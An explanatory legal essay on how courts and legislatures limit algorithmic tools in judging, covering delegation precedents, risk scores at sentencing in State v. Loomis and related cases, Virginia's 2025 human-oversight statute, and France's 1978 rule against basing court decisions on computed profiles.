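# Which parts of judging courts and legislatures have refused to hand to algorithms

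## What does a judge do that could be handed to a machine?

Algorithms in judging are computer programs that do or assist with a judge's work. Some courts have used them for years, for instance to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or to issue orders for unpaid debts. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, judges and arbitrators (private decision-makers who settle disputes by the parties' consent) have also been able to use programs that write legal prose on request. Legislatures, appeal courts and judicial councils have forbidden some of these uses, limited others and left many alone. Most of their rules apply to a particular task within a case, so an account of the rules has to start with those tasks.

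### A burglary case from file to judgment

In an invented case, a woman sees a man wheel a bicycle out of her neighbour's garage at two in the morning. Police arrest Peter Novak, aged 24, two streets away and without a bicycle. The prosecutor charges him with burglary of a dwelling, and a judge hears the case without a jury.

The judge's first job is *putting the file in order*. The file holds a police report, two witness statements, some phone records and Novak's criminal record, and somebody has to index it, build a chronology and check the deadlines. Most of this work is clerical, but a summary that leaves out one line of the phone records could ruin Novak's defence before the hearing starts.

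The judge then *finds facts*. The witness says she recognised Novak under a street lamp. Novak says he was walking home from his sister's flat, and his sister agrees. The judge has to decide whom to believe, which lawyers call a finding of credibility, and whether the evidence as a whole meets the criminal standard of proof.

The statute punishes burglary of a "dwelling" more heavily than burglary of other buildings. This garage shares a wall with the house but has no door into it. A judge who decides whether "dwelling" covers such a garage is *interpreting law*. *Applying* it means combining that reading with the facts, which requires deciding whether Novak entered the garage and whether he meant to steal when he did. Applying the law is close to automatic for a parking fine, but rarely so when a judge must decide intent.

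Suppose the judge convicts Novak, who has two earlier convictions, a job he started in March, and debts. *Assessing the person* then means judging how dangerous he is, how blameworthy he is, and what prison would do to him. *Choosing the sanction* is a further step, because two judges who agree about everything so far can still disagree about whether he should go to prison if one cares more about protecting the public and the other about keeping him in work. The verdict and the sanction together make up the outcome.

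The judge must also *give reasons*, a written explanation of the decision that a higher court can review. Novak's lawyer will search them for mistakes. Last, the judge signs the judgment and so *answers for the result*. An appeal court can reverse the judgment, a disciplinary body can question the judge's conduct, and Novak knows who sent him to prison. Software complicates this last part. Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, asks whether the judge who signed or whoever created the program is responsible for an error in a judgment that the judge drafted with AI.

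Each of these tasks is a *component of judging*, a separable part of deciding a case. Not everyone accepts that judging can be divided this way. Paar (2026), in *Justice Not Found*, grants that AI can present facts, summarize evidence, state the law and offer an opinion as a judge would, but argues that the essence of judging lies beyond those tasks. The components do overlap. Kyrou (2026), the judge who heads Australia's largest tribunal, points out that a tool meant to make a text more readable can change its legal meaning, so that an edit to the reasons becomes an interpretation of law. Still, courts divided up this work long before they had computers, and their rulings are hard to follow without the division.

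### Tools, and how far a court relies on them

Three kinds of tool come up often. A *fixed-rule program* applies rules that people wrote beforehand. It could calculate the sentencing range from the charge and Novak's two convictions, and a lawyer could check every step.

A *risk score* is a number estimating how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court, computed from data on groups of past defendants. If Novak scores seven out of ten, the number describes how people with similar records and ages behaved and includes nothing about the bicycle. A risk score can inform a judge's assessment of the person and, through that, the sanction. The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of one in sentencing in *State v. Loomis* (2016).

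A *language model* is an AI system that writes text in response to a written request, such as the model behind ChatGPT. It can help with nearly every component of judging. It can summarise the file, propose a reading of "dwelling", compare the witness statements and write the reasons. It can also produce a *hallucinated citation*, a reference to a case or text that does not exist.

What a court does with the output matters at least as much as the kind of tool. Reliance comes in four degrees:

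- **The tool informs.** The judge reads Novak's score, or a summary of the file, and then decides. This is *advisory use*: the output is one input to a decision that a human then makes.
- **The tool drafts.** The program produces a text and a human revises and adopts it. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, describes a working example, which the American Arbitration Association introduced in November 2025 for low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses. The program summarises the submissions, the parties check the summary, and the program then drafts an award for a trained human arbitrator to review and finalise.
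- **The tool decides unless someone objects.** A *payment order* suits this arrangement. It is a court order to pay a debt, issued on the creditor's statement alone, and it lapses into an ordinary case if the debtor objects.
- **The tool decides finally.** The output is the judgment, and no objection brings the case before a human judge.

Lawyers use the term *automated decision* for one that has a legal or similar effect on a person and that no human is meaningfully involved in making. The four labels describe formal arrangements, so a judge who adopts every draft without reading it is still at the second degree.

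A rule can therefore be strict about one part of a judge's work and relaxed about another, or allow a tool to inform a decision but not draft it, so "the court banned AI" is almost never an adequate description.

### What a refusal is worth

Refusals also differ in legal force. A *statute* has the most. It binds every court in the country, and the legislature can specify in it what happens when someone breaks the rule. The statute can make the resulting decision void, give the losing party grounds to have a court set it aside, or punish whoever broke the rule. If the legislature specifies no consequence, the courts have to work one out.

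An appellate ruling binds the courts below, and a judge who ignores it can expect to be reversed. Only the reasoning that the result depended on is binding. In the High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026), one judge, writing separately, made the much-discussed remarks about judges and AI, and the other two expressly declined to address the subject. Those remarks may persuade a later court but do not bind it.

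A *court policy*, such as a practice direction or a code of conduct, governs the people who work in that court. According to Kyrou, Australia has no special statute on AI in courts, so its courts and tribunals have mostly acted through such policies. The code for non-judicial members of his own tribunal prohibits them from using generative AI for guidance on the outcome, to produce any part of their reasons, or for feedback on reasons they have already written. A member who breaks the code risks discipline, but a party who wants the decision overturned would ordinarily need something more, such as proof that the member never really decided the case.

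The weakest form is the *non-binding guideline*, though it can be worded as a command. In March 2026 the Council of Chief Justices of Australia and New Zealand published a conduct guide that says "Judges must not use Generative AI for judicial decision-making." The Council is a non-statutory body, however, and for detailed rules the guide refers judges to whatever their own jurisdiction has issued. The Johannesburg court that heard *FJL v TGO* cautions acting judges at induction to use AI with extreme care and not to rely on it for citations or case summaries. It also invites them to consider British and UNESCO guidelines, because South Africa had none of its own when the court gave judgment in July 2026. Breaching a guideline carries no penalty in itself, though a disciplinary body might well treat the guideline as evidence of how a careful judge behaves.

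A judge can face an investigation while the order stands, as in *FJL v TGO*, where both sides accepted that false citations did not make the judgment void. Earlier that month, India's Supreme Court had taken the opposite view of such judgments.

### Clerks, assistants and special masters

Judges handed parts of their work to other people long before they could hand them to software, and losing parties complained about it. Much of the vocabulary in today's disputes comes from those complaints, including *non-delegable*, which describes a task the judge must perform personally.

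In the United States, judges get most of their help from law clerks, usually recent graduates who work for a judge for a year or two. The practice is established enough to have an official manual, the Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020), now in its fourth edition since 1977. Above the Law's *Should Judges Write Their Own Opinions* (2016) cites a study that found as many as 95 percent of federal judges delegate the drafting of opinions. A former appeals-court clerk, writing in Dorf on Law's *Law Clerks, Judicial Power, and the Code of Silence* (2018), recalls that clerks with no legal experience prepared memos before the hearing and wrote the first drafts of decisions after it. The same writer reports that Judge Richard Posner, who drafted his own opinions, thought only a handful of other federal judges did. A study cited secondhand and one judge's impression are weak evidence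 for an exact share, but both suggest that most federal judges delegate the drafting.

American courts tolerate this because, in theory, the judge still decides. Chief Judge Kozinski of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed a misconduct complaint over a court clerk who had flagged possible defects in a party's papers, reasoning that the judge had kept the final decision about whether the papers were defective and what to do about it.

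The Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa's *Total Support Management v Diversified Health Systems* (2002) is about the closest thing to a test case, from before chatbots, on how to show that a judge let someone else make the decision. The sellers of a pharmaceutical business had taken a dispute over the price to an arbitrator, Peter Reynolds, who had been an attorney for about forty years. Reynolds had an assistant, Dario Milo, whose hourly fee the parties had agreed to pay. The sellers lost and went to court. When they saw from the fee schedules how much Milo had done, they added the complaint that the award was really his.

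Nobody disputed that Milo had taken notes, done research, discussed the merits with Reynolds and written the first draft of the award. The court held that using an assistant was not objectionable in itself, but that an arbitrator may not delegate the judgment the parties chose him to give, unless they agree otherwise, and that an assistant may never usurp the decision. The test was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues", which depends on the facts of each case.

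Here the facts favoured Reynolds, and the award stood. He swore that he had told Milo his views as the hearing went along, including the result he had in mind, before Milo started the draft. He had then disagreed with parts of the draft, disliked its structure and spent 15 hours considering and reworking it.

Almost all of this evidence came from Reynolds himself. The fee schedule confirmed the hours, but the sellers had no facts to dispute his account of how he had spent them. A test of whether someone exercised his own judgment is hard for outsiders to apply, and a party who sees only the finished text will usually have less evidence than these sellers had.

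The court also found that Reynolds had made a "cardinal" error by treating one condition in the contract as no longer in dispute when the sellers had never conceded it. It let the award stand because an honest mistake is not misconduct and the contract ruled out an appeal. The award survived because the right person had made it, and on the court's reasoning, even a flawless award should have been set aside if Milo had decided it on his own.

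Milo, now a partner in a Johannesburg law firm, returned to the case in September 2026. He argues that South African courts would set aside an award if the arbitrator had effectively left the decision to an AI tool, though parties who know what they are agreeing to could give the tool a larger role. Comparing the case to an arbitrator's use of AI is fair up to a point, but the order of events may differ. Milo already had Reynolds's conclusion when he drafted, whereas an arbitrator who uploads the file and asks for an award receives the conclusion with the draft.

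*La Buy v. Howes Leather* (1957), a U.S. Supreme Court case (*U.S. Reports, Volume 352*), concerns other components of judging, finding facts and applying law. Judge La Buy, a federal trial judge in Illinois, was handling two antitrust cases, one of them brought by 87 operators of shoe repair shops, and had already heard many motions in them. When he learned that one trial would take six weeks, he referred both cases to a special master, an outsider appointed by a judge to do a defined task. The master, a practising lawyer, was to hear the evidence and report findings of fact and conclusions of law. All the parties objected to the referral.

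The governing rule of procedure made such references "the exception and not the rule". La Buy justified his by citing a congested calendar, the length of the trials and the complexity of the cases. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected all three grounds and said complexity was instead a reason to have an experienced judge. The majority held that masters exist to aid judges with specific duties, and that these references came to "little less than an abdication of the judicial function". It reached this conclusion even though the master would only have reported to La Buy, who would have kept the formal authority to decide.

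The majority did accept that one part of the work could go to a master. If La Buy first decided whether the defendants were liable, a master might then take the evidence on each plaintiff's losses and add up the figures. This divides the work by task, and the task a judge may delegate is laborious but can be checked.

An appeals court had used an unusually strong remedy, a writ of mandamus (an order compelling an official to do a duty), to make La Buy take the cases back before any trial began. Four justices dissented because they thought the appeals court should have waited for a final judgment. The decision interprets a procedural rule that a rule-maker could have rewritten, so it is weaker authority for a permanent limit on delegation than the phrase about abdication suggests.

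### The natural judge

Many civil-law countries, whose legal systems build on codes more than on precedent, have a constitutional principle of the *natural judge*, which requires that a case go to the judge whom the law designated beforehand. Kern (2025), in *Lawful Judge and Efficiency in Case Assignment*, explains that the principle is meant to stop anyone, whether a litigant, a minister or in Germany even a court president, from steering a case towards a convenient judge. Germany's Constitutional Court applies it strictly. Before each calendar year begins, every court must adopt a plan that assigns all future cases by abstract criteria, such as the date of filing or the first letter of the defendant's surname.

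A fixed-rule program could carry out such a plan, and the principle gives a court some reason to prefer one, because a program leaves nobody any discretion. The requirement to designate the judge in advance does not obviously exclude a machine from deciding the case itself either, since a statute could name the software beforehand as easily as it names a court. The objection has to rest on the meaning of "judge". Colombia's Constitutional Court made that objection in 2024, when it held that being human is an essential element of the natural judge. It based this on the country's present institutions and rules, which make no provision for a machine judge.

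## May a risk score decide whether someone goes to prison, or for how long?

American agencies used statistical scores to plan the supervision of released offenders as early as 1923, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2017). Sentencing judges began to see such scores much later, in some states because the legislature mandated it. By 2016 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment at sentencing, and Oklahoma required one before an offender could qualify for any community punishment. The leading ruling on whether the U.S. Constitution limits the use of risk scores at sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), usually called *State v. Loomis*.

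### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting. They believed he had driven the car, but Loomis said he had driven it only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in", which in Wisconsin lets the judge consider them at sentencing. The two convictions carried a maximum of seventeen and a half years.

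Judge Scott Horne ordered a presentence report, the background document that a corrections officer prepares on an offender, and it came with a COMPAS assessment. COMPAS is a commercial tool that Northpointe designed to help prison and probation staff place, manage and treat offenders. It uses the offender's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from one to ten: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general, and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three. The report also included a warning that risk scores are not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.

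The prosecutor cited the scores anyway as factors in choosing the sentence. Judge Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record, his history under supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

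Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, the psychologist David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment, and that the judge did not know whether the tool compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. Judge Horne refused, saying that the score had only corroborated his own view and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his decision without a dissent.

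### Secrecy, group data and gender

Loomis argued that using the score violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways.

Loomis first objected that he could not check whether the score was accurate, because Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret and does not reveal how it weighs the factors. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the U.S. Supreme Court threw out a death sentence because the trial judge had used information that the defence never saw. The Wisconsin court replied that Loomis and the judge had seen the same document, which listed 21 questions and answers about his past, including twelve earlier arrests. The court said he could have corrected any wrong answers or argued that other evidence showed the scores to be mistaken.

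That answers a complaint about the inputs better than a complaint about the formula. Loomis could dispute the number of arrests on his record, say twelve, but he could not show that COMPAS gave them too much weight. The Department of Justice thought the Wisconsin court had reached the right result, but it acknowledged that a secret formula may contain a flaw that a defendant cannot effectively counter with other evidence. It noted that Ohio, Indiana and Missouri had avoided this problem by developing tools with public scoring methods.

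His second complaint was that COMPAS describes groups, whereas Wisconsin law entitled him to an individualised sentence. The court agreed that a score can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual, and that a sentence in which the score was the determinative factor would raise a due process problem. But it thought a judge who weighs the score alongside everything else has more information about the defendant and can therefore better individualise the sentence.

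The third complaint concerned gender. Loomis believed that COMPAS counts being male as a risk factor, while the state maintained that it only compares men with other men. *Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016) reports that Northpointe's guide lists separate comparison groups for men and women, but gender could still enter the calculation elsewhere. The court did not resolve the disagreement. It reasoned that men reoffend more often than women on average, so a tool that ignored gender would be inaccurate for both, and that Loomis had not shown that Judge Horne relied on gender.

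Loomis had not raised an equal protection claim, so the court in his case did not decide whether equal protection allows a sentencing score to treat men and women differently. Accurate statistics are a weaker defence against such a claim. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that set a higher beer-buying age for men, even though the state had figures on young men's drinking to support it.

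### A group that reoffends at a rate of 60 percent

The argument from group data is the most general of the three, because it would apply even to a tool that had a public formula and didn't use gender.

Suppose that researchers have followed 100 earlier defendants who resembled Peter Novak, the invented burglar, in age, record and employment, and that the police arrested 60 of them again within two years. That figure is plausible. When the non-profit newsroom ProPublica checked COMPAS scores against later records in Florida, 61 percent of the people rated likely to reoffend did so, but only 20 percent of those flagged for violence later committed a violent crime.

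Even if Novak's 60 percent is perfectly accurate, the tool would have given the same figure to all 100 people, including the 40 who stayed out of trouble. A judge who imprisoned the whole group to prevent new crimes would have prevented none by imprisoning those 40. The judge could not have used the score to identify them, because they look like the other 60 on everything the tool measures.

A COMPAS score is also a less direct prediction than this example suggests, because it ranks a person against a comparison group. Freeman explains that a seven on the one-to-ten scale means the person scored higher than roughly 60 percent of that group, not that they have a 70 percent chance of reoffending. Someone can rank high in a mostly low-risk group and still be unlikely to reoffend. According to Wisconsin's own corrections department, a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early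 age and has failed under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence.

This proves less about prediction than Loomis wanted, because judges also reason from groups.

 

A judge who expects a man with two convictions to reoffend is relying on what other people with two convictions have done, usually without having counted them. If nothing else is known about Novak, 60 percent is a reasonable estimate for him too. So the argument shows only that a score is not a finding about the defendant in the way his two convictions are, not that judges should ignore statistics.

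The Wisconsin court had a second reason for caution, which would apply even if the tool predicted reoffending perfectly. Sentences are meant to punish and deter as well as to prevent the offender's next crime, and the chance that a burglar will reoffend does not change how blameworthy the burglary was. The court therefore called a risk tool "a poor fit" for setting the length and severity of a sentence.

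### What the score may and may not do

A Wisconsin judge may not use a COMPAS score:

- to determine whether an offender goes to prison;
- to determine how severe the sentence is; or
- as the determinative factor in judging whether supervision outside prison would be safe and effective.

The judge may consider the score when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether an offender can be supervised safely and effectively in the community, and what terms of probation or supervision to set, such as drug testing or electronic monitoring. The score may never be the determinative factor, and the judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

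Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must list these limits and carry five cautions:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data and identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
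- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court expected officials to update the cautions as research progressed.

These limits are hard to apply. Diverting someone from prison is a decision about whether that person goes to prison, which is the first thing a score may not determine. Suppose that two burglars both face prison and the judge sends one to a treatment programme, partly because of a low score. The other burglar's high score is then part of the reason he goes to prison. Perhaps the court meant that a score may be used only to help keep someone out of prison. That would be a defensible policy, but it would require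 the judge to decide who is "prison-bound" before seeing the score.

The word "determinative" is also a problem. In upholding the sentence, the court gave weight to Judge Horne's statement that he would have imposed the same one without the score. If that is the test, a score that tips a close case is determinative and therefore forbidden. A judge who follows the rule strictly can then use COMPAS only for reassurance about a sentence they would have imposed anyway.

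Judge Horne had named the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation, but the Supreme Court found that he had given the score "little or no weight". The sentencing transcript partly supports this finding, because Horne discussed the crime and Loomis's record at length. Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if it had not mentioned COMPAS. But the claim that the score changed nothing came from Horne himself, when Loomis was asking him to undo the sentence. The South African court in the Reynolds arbitration had to rely on the same sort of evidence.

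### The concurrences and the petition to Washington

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but worried that her colleagues had used "consider" and "rely" as if they meant the same thing. In her reading, a judge may consider COMPAS by weighing it with other factors, but relying on it for the sentence would violate due process. She took the distinction from a dictionary, and it is less clear in a courtroom, because a judge who gives a factor any weight is depending on it a little.

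Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority but would also have required sentencing judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, so that an appeal court had something to review. She said the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had got few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get", and she had dissented when it refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief explaining the tool.

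Loomis then petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court, which in March 2017 asked the federal government for its views. Wisconsin urged the justices not to take the case. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition* (2017) framed the question as whether a court may consider a risk assessment without basing the sentence on it. That framing assumed the court had not based Loomis's sentence on the assessment, which was the point he most needed to dispute.

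The federal government also recommended against review, though more cautiously. It thought that scores at sentencing raised new constitutional questions that might deserve the Court's attention, but not in this case, because Judge Horne would have imposed the same sentence anyway. It said some uses might breach due process, such as withholding the factual inputs from the defendant, or building a secret score into a sentencing "matrix" or a presumptive prison term. The Court denied the petition on June 26, 2017. A denial sets no precedent and does not endorse the ruling below, so *Loomis* binds Wisconsin's lower courts, while courts elsewhere may follow it but don't have to.

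### Can a judge disregard a number?

The best-known criticism of the ruling, an unsigned *Harvard Law Review* comment also titled *State v. Loomis*, argued that the warnings would not change how judges treat the scores. A judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" about minority offenders is not told which studies or how serious their findings are, so cannot tell whether to treat a score of eight as a seven or ignore it. The judge cannot work this out alone, because the formula is secret and most judges are not trained to assess one. Abrahamson's account of the oral argument suggests that the state's highest court could not work it out either.

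The comment also doubted that a judge can set a score aside after seeing it. It cited *anchoring*, the tendency for an available figure to pull later judgments towards it, even when the figure is poor evidence. An anchored judge might add a year to a sentence and sincerely believe that the score had played no part, so asking the judge afterwards whether it mattered is a weak check. The comment preferred stricter measures, such as excluding tools with secret methods or restricting scores until more research exists.

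The court trusted judges to use their discretion and required them to give reasons. It noted that Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with a risk score in about 10 percent of cases, and said it expected judges to exercise the same independence. The cautions would help judges decide how much weight to give a score. Judges would also have to name independent grounds for the sentence, so an appeal court could see whether it could stand without the score.

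That duty would catch a judge who wrote only that COMPAS showed a high risk, but not one who gave five years instead of four because of the score, since the crime and the record would usually support either sentence. Criminal sentencing leaves judges a wide range, and a required explanation cannot reveal much about what influenced their choice within it.

### The dispute over race

In May 2016, seven weeks before the *Loomis* decision, ProPublica published an analysis comparing the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 47.7 percent of white defendants as low risk. Freeman misreports the second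 pair of figures as the share of low-rated people who later reoffended.

Northpointe disputed the analysis. Its main reply was that similar proportions of high-rated Black and white defendants went on to reoffend, so a high rating was about equally reliable for both races. Both sides' figures can be correct, even though they seem to conflict.

Suppose that a tool sorts two groups of 100 people into high and low risk, and that in both groups 70 percent of the high-rated and 30 percent of the low-rated reoffend. The rating then means the same thing for everybody. In group A the tool rates 60 people high, and in group B only 20, because the members of A have longer arrest records. The results are as follows:

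| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 60 | 20 |
| Reoffend in total | 54 | 38 |
| Do not reoffend | 46 | 62 |
| Rated high risk but do not reoffend | 18 | 6 |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 39% | 10% |

Among people who would never have reoffended, those in group A are about four times as likely as those in group B to get a high rating. Later in 2016, statisticians proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can make its ratings equally reliable for both groups and also make each kind of error equally common in both. Someone has to choose which kind of equality matters more. It is also unclear what the records measure, since an arrest reflects where police patrol as well as what people do.

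None of this was at issue in *Loomis*, because Loomis had conceded that possible racial discrimination was not before the Wisconsin court. The justices mentioned the research only to explain one of their warnings.

### Indiana, Kansas, Iowa and Canada

Wisconsin took much of its rule from Indiana. In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court heard an appeal by a man sentenced as a habitual offender to six years, two of them suspended, for receiving stolen property. He complained that the trial judge had treated his two test scores as an aggravating circumstance, a fact that justifies a harsher sentence. One score came from the LSI-R, a questionnaire on which a probation officer rates things like a person's record, family, friends and attitudes. The other came from a screening test for substance dependence.

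The Indiana justices unanimously held that such scores are neither aggravating nor mitigating circumstances and do not set the length of a sentence, partly because a probation officer's ratings might differ from what the judge would find on the same evidence. They also quoted the LSI-R manual, which states that the instrument "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty". But they were much more supportive of the tools than Wisconsin's justices would be. They held that judges may, and if possible should, use the scores in deciding how an offender serves a sentence, including whether to suspend all or part of it. Since an offender whose whole sentence is suspended does not go to prison, a score may well influence whether someone is imprisoned.

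The Kansas case was about whether a defendant could see his full risk assessment. John Keith Walls pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and the guidelines called for probation. A Kansas statute allowed the judge to assign him to the stricter of two supervision programmes only if his LSI-R score showed moderate risk or above, and his showed high risk. Walls, who had no violent record, asked to see the assessment, but the judge gave him only the cover page, which listed summary scores.

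In *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals vacated Walls's sentence and held that state law and due process both entitled him to see the questions, the answers and the score for each item in his LSI-R risk assessment. The statute required the sentencing judge to rely on the LSI-R, so a defendant who could not check it had no way to contest the basis for the decision. The ruling is compatible with *Loomis*, because Loomis had received his questions and answers, and the Kansas court expressly excluded proprietary material from its order. The opinion is unpublished, which limits its value as precedent. Unlike Loomis, Walls got a new sentencing hearing. His original sentence had denied him a milder form of probation.

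An Iowa case came closest to testing a score that affected the sentence. Montez Guise pleaded guilty to burglary under a deal in which the prosecutor recommended a suspended sentence. The presentence report mentioned, in a single sentence, that the Iowa Risk Revised tool indicated supervision "at an intensive level". The judge cited that risk level as a reason for rejecting the deal and sent Guise to prison for up to ten years. Iowa's court of appeals reversed because no legislation authorised the tool's use at sentencing. It had reached a similar conclusion in *State of Iowa v. Sean David Gordon* (2018).

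In *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* (2018), the Iowa Supreme Court reinstated the sentence without deciding whether the judge had used the risk score properly. It held that Guise had never argued the point about legislation and had raised due process too late, since his lawyer had not objected at sentencing. *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (American Judges Association, 2018) reports that the court disposed of the constitutional challenges in *Gordon* and a third case, *Buesing*, in the same way that day. The rulings neither approve nor forbid risk scores. Justice Brent Appel, concurring, objected to bare conclusions "mounted on spikes and paraded around our courtrooms" and wrote that Iowa law requires the statistics behind them. He added that by 2017 a competent defence lawyer should have known how to attack a risk tool.

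In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a case about prison administration, a Métis prisoner named Jeffrey Ewert objected that the federal prison service was assessing him with psychological and risk tools that had not been shown to work for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had breached its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate, because it had known of the concern for years and kept using the tools without investigating. The court rejected his constitutional claims and did not find that the tools were biased. Wisconsin's justices had responded to a similar gap in the research by requiring a warning, whereas the Canadian court made the agency responsible for doing the research.

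### Virginia's statute

Virginia's legislature took a broader approach in *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), section 19.2-11.14 of the state code, which took effect on July 1, 2025. The statute covers any machine-based system or algorithm that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions, a definition broad enough to include COMPAS, a simple points calculator or a language model.

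The statute applies to decisions on pre-trial detention or release, prosecution, adjudication, sentencing, probation, parole, correctional supervision and rehabilitation. Each of these stages includes several components of judging. Adjudication, for example, includes finding facts and applying law, and sentencing includes assessing the person and choosing the sanction. The legislature did not mention writing reasons. At every stage the judicial officer or other responsible person must make the decision, and nobody may make it "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". Defendants may challenge the use of a tool's recommendation or prediction in any way the law already permits.

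The bill before the Virginia General Assembly was at first narrower and, in one respect, stricter. An early draft, headed "Criminal justice risk assessments", defined human oversight as a qualified person reviewing and approving a tool's output before anyone uses it. A later draft allowed a tool's output to inform a decision but not to be its "sole basis", and required a human to make the final decision. Its list of decisions did not include sentencing. The next version added sentencing, assigned each decision to the responsible official, and forbade decisions made "solely on the basis of" a tool's recommendation or prediction.

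Governor Glenn Youngkin then sent the bill back with amendments. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025) describes the main one as "clarifying language regarding a human decision-maker". According to The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025), court reporters supported the idea, and their national association had approached the governor's office about the bill.

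The amendment changed what the bill allowed, because it dropped the "sole basis" wording, the only phrase that limited how much weight a tool could carry. That wording would have forbidden a judge from choosing prison solely because of a score of nine. Under the statute as enacted, a judge who does so has arguably complied, because a human was involved and the right official made the decision. The bill's sponsor, Delegate Cliff Hayes, had described its purpose as "preventing over-reliance on artificial intelligence tools", as quoted in WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025).

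The practical loss may be small, since a judge could have satisfied the old wording by adding a sentence about the defendant's record. A Virginia court could also hold that an official who merely copies a score has not "made" the decision, much as the South African court asked whether Reynolds had exercised his own judgment. But the legislature set no penalty for breaking the statute and did not specify what happens to a decision that violates it. It also did not require anyone to show defendants how a tool reached its prediction, so a defendant in Loomis's position could object to the score in Virginia and still not learn how the program calculated it.

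## May a computed profile of a person be the ground of a ruling?

Virginia's legislators considered forbidding decisions based "solely" on a tool's prediction and then dropped the phrase. European Union law has used similar wording since 1995 for decisions about people in general. France has had a stricter rule for court rulings since 1978.

### The French act of 1978

France's first data protection act dates from January 6, 1978. Article 2 of its final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), has two rules on profiles. No court decision involving an assessment of human conduct may have as its ground (*fondement*) an automated processing of information that defines the person's profile or personality. For public administrations and private bodies, the rule adds one word, so that the profile may not be the *sole* ground (*seul fondement*)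 of such a decision.

Suppose that Peter Novak, the invented burglar, is awaiting trial, and a judge refuses to release him because a program rates him a high risk, he has two convictions, and he might put pressure on the witness. The refusal breaks the rule for courts because the score is one of its grounds. The judge has to leave out the score and decide whether the other two reasons are enough. A housing office that rejected him because of a score and some unpaid rent would comply with the weaker rule, which only forbids using a score as the sole ground. A second ground would also have satisfied the rule in Virginia.

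The French legislators presumably had a reason for writing "sole" in one sentence and leaving it out of the one before, which weighs against reading "ground" as only the deciding consideration. That narrower reading is possible, and it would bring the French rule close to Wisconsin's ban on a determinative score in *State v. Loomis*. But the omission was not a last-minute slip, since the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique et aux libertés* (1977), the version the upper house passed five weeks before the final text, already had a separate rule for courts.

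The rule has no exceptions, but it covers only part of a judge's work. It doesn't cover a program that calculates the interest on a debt, which doesn't assess anyone's conduct, or one that searches case law, which doesn't profile anyone. The rule also bars a judge only from basing a decision on a profile, not from reading one. If the judge is swayed by Novak's score but leaves it out of the reasons, an appeal court can't tell from them that the rule was broken.

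### Why legislators distrusted profiles

The act grew out of a 1975 report by the Commission informatique et libertés, often called the Tricot report after its general rapporteur, Bernard Tricot. The government had appointed the commission after an outcry over SAFARI, a plan to use a single identifier for every person across all public files. The commission found few abuses of computing in France and worried mostly about the future.

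One of the commission's worries was that people who build computer models would end up making the decisions. Officials come to regard the model-builders as the most competent people, and the speed and detail of the results impress them further. The official in charge usually cannot analyze the model and has only common sense to set against it. The commission advised decision-makers to treat a model as one tool among others and never to rely on its conclusions alone. It also wanted people to be able to dispute the "truths" that computers produce. Article 3 of the act accordingly gave everyone the right to know and contest both the information and the reasoning in automated processing whose results are used against them.

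This only partly explains the court rule. The passage on models concerns subjects such as urban transport and river basins, and advice not to rely on a model *alone* supports only the weaker of the two rules.

A better argument for treating courts separately appeared in 2018, when the government proposed letting administrations make some individual decisions entirely by algorithm. According to an amendment in the Sénat, a program can miss relevant circumstances because nobody programmed it to consider them, so algorithms should handle only cases that call for no discretion. Deciding whether Novak is dangerous calls for a great deal of discretion. The same amendment would have barred courts from basing any decision on profiling.

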